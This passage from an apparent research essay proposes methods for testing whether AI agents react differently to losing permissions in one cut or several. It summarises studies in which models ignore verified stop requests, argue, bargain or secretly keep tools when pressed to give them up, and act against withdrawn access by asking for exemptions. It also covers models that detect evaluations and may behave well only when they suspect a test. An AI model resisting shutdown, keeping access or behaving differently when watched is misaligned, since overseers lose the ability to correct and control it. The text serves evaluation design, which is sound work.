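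*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the nearest equivalent to changing the order of cuts. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on writing, planning and coding tasks, each in three versions with equivalent final information.

| Order of information | Success, Pro | Success, Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
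| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Lin and colleagues propose that a model given an ambiguous request settles on one reading and later patches its answer instead of starting again. They looked for traces of the abandoned reading in the final answers. When the ambiguous request came first, these traces were about twice as common in coding tasks as in writing tasks, probably because an early assumption about a program affects its whole structure.

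An agent could make the same mistake with permissions. If it plans a report around live web searches and then loses web access, it may keep the structure of that plan and do poor work. If it loses access before planning, it may do well. The agent ends with the same permissions in both cases, and it need not have any attitude to the restriction in either.

When Lin and colleagues told models to discard their earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer, success rose from 17.5% to 27.5% and the measured traces disappeared. They call this experiment small, and they used one of the tested models as the judge. They also concede that their results don't rule out a simple bias towards recent messages.

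### Reactions to a stop request

For each model and dataset, Biyani and colleagues tried six wordings of the stop request at ten positions in each of 50 tasks or recorded conversations. The table gives the percentage of non-compliant responses when the models could verify the request.

| Model | Software repairs | Command-line tasks | Developer conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
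| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A separate model then sorted the non-compliant responses by stated reason. These are the most common reasons, as percentages of those responses.

| Stated reason | Software repairs | Command-line tasks | Developer conversations |
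|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 23.9 | 9.1 |
| The request seems suspicious | 7.8 | 38.6 | 20.7 |
| The task comes first | 12.0 | 22.0 | 25.8 |
| The work is nearly finished | 14.4 | 5.4 | 8.0 |
| Agrees to stop, but selects "defer" | 1.8 | 0.0 | 18.5 |

Some of these responses look more like mistakes than resistance. In almost a fifth of those from the developer conversations, the model accepted the order but used the wrong command. After a warning that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop at once, Kimi wrote that it needed to apply its fix quickly, apparently taking the order to stop as a reason to hurry.

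The experiment varies the wording and timing of one request, but not the route by which an agent loses its permissions. Its timing results are still useful for designing a test of route dependence. On command-line tasks, Qwen's non-compliance fell from 21.6% in the first tenth of the recording to 2.9% in the last, while DeepSeek's rose from 1.0% to 8.7%. Averaging over models would hide much of both changes, so a tester should analyse each model separately.

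### Reactions to losing tools

Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) come closer to testing partial cuts in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, because some of their tests remove an agent's capabilities but leave it running. They trained versions of Qwen3.5-35B on examples written to fit a constitution, a list of principles for the model's conduct. The *virtuous* constitution encourages autonomy, dignity and the pursuit of excellence. The *subordinate* one requires the model to accept goals and limits set by people. For comparison, they trained another version only to be helpful.

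In a conversational test, an AI model plays a colleague who presses the agent over several turns to give up tools, data or permissions. A judge scores how strongly the agent resists, from 1 to 10. An agent that agrees at once scores 1 or 2, one that argues or bargains scores 5 to 7, and one that refuses or secretly keeps its access scores 8 or more. The score doesn't depend on whether the agent had good reason to object. In an email test, the agent reads that its organisation has withdrawn its execution tool and data feeds, and the judge records whether it acts against the decision, for example by asking for an exemption.

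| Training | Retention score | Acted against the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful only | 4.95 | 57.7% |
| Virtuous, 1,000 examples | 5.35 | 51.0% |
| Virtuous, 2,000 examples | 5.55 | 46.7% |
| Subordinate, 1,000 examples | 3.60 | 44.2% |
| Subordinate, 2,000 examples | 4.25 | 26.0% |

The subordinate models gave up their capabilities more readily on both measures. With only ten conversational scenarios, the difference between 5.55 and 4.25 could be chance, but the corresponding difference in the email test is much too large to be chance. The virtuous models resisted losing capabilities more strongly than the helpful-only model in conversation but objected less often by email, so a tester who used only one of these measures could reach the wrong conclusion about a model's attitude to losing tools.

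Readiness to give up tools also came with a greater willingness to authorise harmful acts. When Del Pinal and colleagues pressured the agents to authorise such acts, such as shipping a contaminated product, the subordinate model with 2,000 examples did so in 63.0% of runs, compared with 8.5% for the virtuous one.

These tests don't vary the route either. The conversational test consists of one demand under growing pressure, and the email test contains one announced decision. But their scenarios would be easy to adapt. One email could withdraw the execution tool and data feeds together, or two emails could withdraw them separately in either order. Every route should be tested in the same settings, because the setting strongly affects how the model acts. The virtuous model with 2,000 examples acted against the withdrawal in 75.0% of runs at a hotel but only 26.2% at a radio station.

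A graded score would also require fewer runs. If scores vary between scenarios as much as they did for that virtuous model, detecting a difference of one point between two routes takes about 53 scenarios per route. But the colleague's messages would have to follow a fixed script, because an AI model that improvises them adds differences of its own.

### Separating memory failures from attitudes

If an agent behaves differently on two routes, the cause may be an attitude to restrictions or the kind of failure that Laban and Lin found. Restarting the agent helps distinguish the two. At the end of each route, the tester saves the completed work and gives it to a new copy of the agent with the same permissions, the same new job and an empty conversation history.

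Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison in *Same Facts, Different Updates*. They asked four models to divide priority for medical treatment between two patients, then asked again with one more fact about them, such as their sex. In one version the model could see its earlier answer, and in the other it started afresh with the same facts. Seeing the earlier answer significantly changed the effect of the added fact in 16 of 32 combinations of model and fact. It made the effect more favourable to one particular patient in 11 of these and less favourable in 5. An agent's own earlier words can therefore change its decisions, and the direction of the change depends on the model.

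Gibson and colleagues needed only 20 runs per condition because they measured the average shift in a probability. Measuring how often a decision flips would have taken many more.

If the restarted agents still differ by route, the final states weren't the same. The routes may have left different files, or a log that the agent can read. If the difference disappears, it came from the conversation history. The tester still needs further comparisons to identify the cause, because a clean context removes the agent's knowledge of the cuts along with everything that might have confused it.

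| Comparison | If memory or attention is the cause | If an attitude to cuts is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Clean context | the difference disappears | the difference disappears |
| Clean context with a one-sentence account of the route | it stays away | it returns |
| Neutral changes on the same schedule | they produce a similar difference | they don't |
| Full history, with current permissions restated at the end | the difference shrinks | it remains |
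| More and smaller cuts | it soon levels off | it may keep growing |

The one-sentence account is the most informative. One copy of the restarted agent reads that the operator removed web access and code execution together, and another reads that the operator removed them on separate days. Neither copy has a long history to lose track of, so if they behave differently, they are responding to the route itself. They may still be treating the route as evidence that more cuts are coming, so the tester should repeat the comparison with a credible assurance that none will follow.

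For the neutral changes, the tester could replace the two cuts with new rules about file names and report formats. These also force the agent to revise its plan, but take nothing away. The rules should be about as disruptive as the cuts, or an ordinary planning failure will look like an attitude to restrictions.

Restating the permissions gives weaker evidence. When Laban and colleagues repeated the whole instruction in a final message, GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 50.4 to 66.5 and GPT-4o's from 59.1 to 76.6. When the models received all the pieces in one message from the start, they scored 84.4 and 90.9 respectively. The reminder recovered only about half of the loss, so a difference that remains after a reminder can still come from a failure of memory or attention.

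The prediction about smaller cuts also comes from their work. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into two pieces made performance unreliable, and splitting it into as many as eight made little further difference. If each cut carried a fixed penalty, the total penalty would grow with every cut. A tester could remove eight permissions in one, two, four or eight notices and see which pattern appears, though other models may not level off similarly.

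The tester can also check what the agent believes about its current permissions by copying it at the end of a run and asking the copy to list them. If the list wrongly includes web access, a later attempt to search the web is probably a mistake. If the list is correct and the agent still tries to reach the web through another program, it hasn't forgotten the restriction. The tester should ask only the copy, because the question would remind the original agent of the restriction.

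None of these comparisons detects what past restrictions have left in the agent's training, since a restarted agent has the same learned habits.

### Why equal behaviour doesn't establish equal values

An agent can value the same state differently depending on the route to it, yet act the same way on both routes. Suppose it values its remaining work at 2 after a joint cut but at 1 after two separate cuts, and its only alternative is to stop, which is worth 0.5. It continues to work in both cases, so the tester sees no difference. If the tester offers another job worth 1.5, the agent declines it after the joint cut but accepts it after the separate ones. In a good test, the tester therefore offers a range of alternatives to find the point at which the agent switches on each route.

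Even this would miss a fixed penalty per cut, because such a penalty doesn't affect the agent's choices afterwards. The tester has to look for it before the cuts happen. For example, the agent could choose whether the operator sends one notice or two, where the single notice takes up slightly more of its work time. An agent that repeatedly gives up the extra time to get a single notice prefers that route, unless it has some practical reason to avoid a second interruption.

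Compliance also reveals nothing about how an agent values the routes if the agent ranks obedience above everything else.

Asking a model about itself is not enough to test for route dependence. In a questionnaire by Del Pinal and colleagues, a model trained simply to "be virtuous" favoured keeping or gaining capabilities in 60.0% of its answers, compared with 50.0% for a model trained on the full virtuous constitution. But in the email test, the "be virtuous" model acted against the loss of its tools less often, 38.8% of the time compared with 46.7%. The difference in the questionnaire could be chance, but the answers clearly didn't predict how the models acted in the email test.

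Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. For the benchmark tasks with a stop request, the average was about 0.95 or higher. In developer conversations, the stop request raised the average from 0.43 to 0.79, close to the 0.81 that the same two models gave to transcripts from real use.

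Notices about permissions could also make the agent suspect a test, and two cuts in quick succession might look more artificial than one. An agent that behaves well when it suspects a test could then appear equally compliant on both routes, even if it would resist the second cut in ordinary use. A tester can reduce this risk by replaying recent conversations from real work and having judges score the transcripts from each route before comparing the agent's behaviour.
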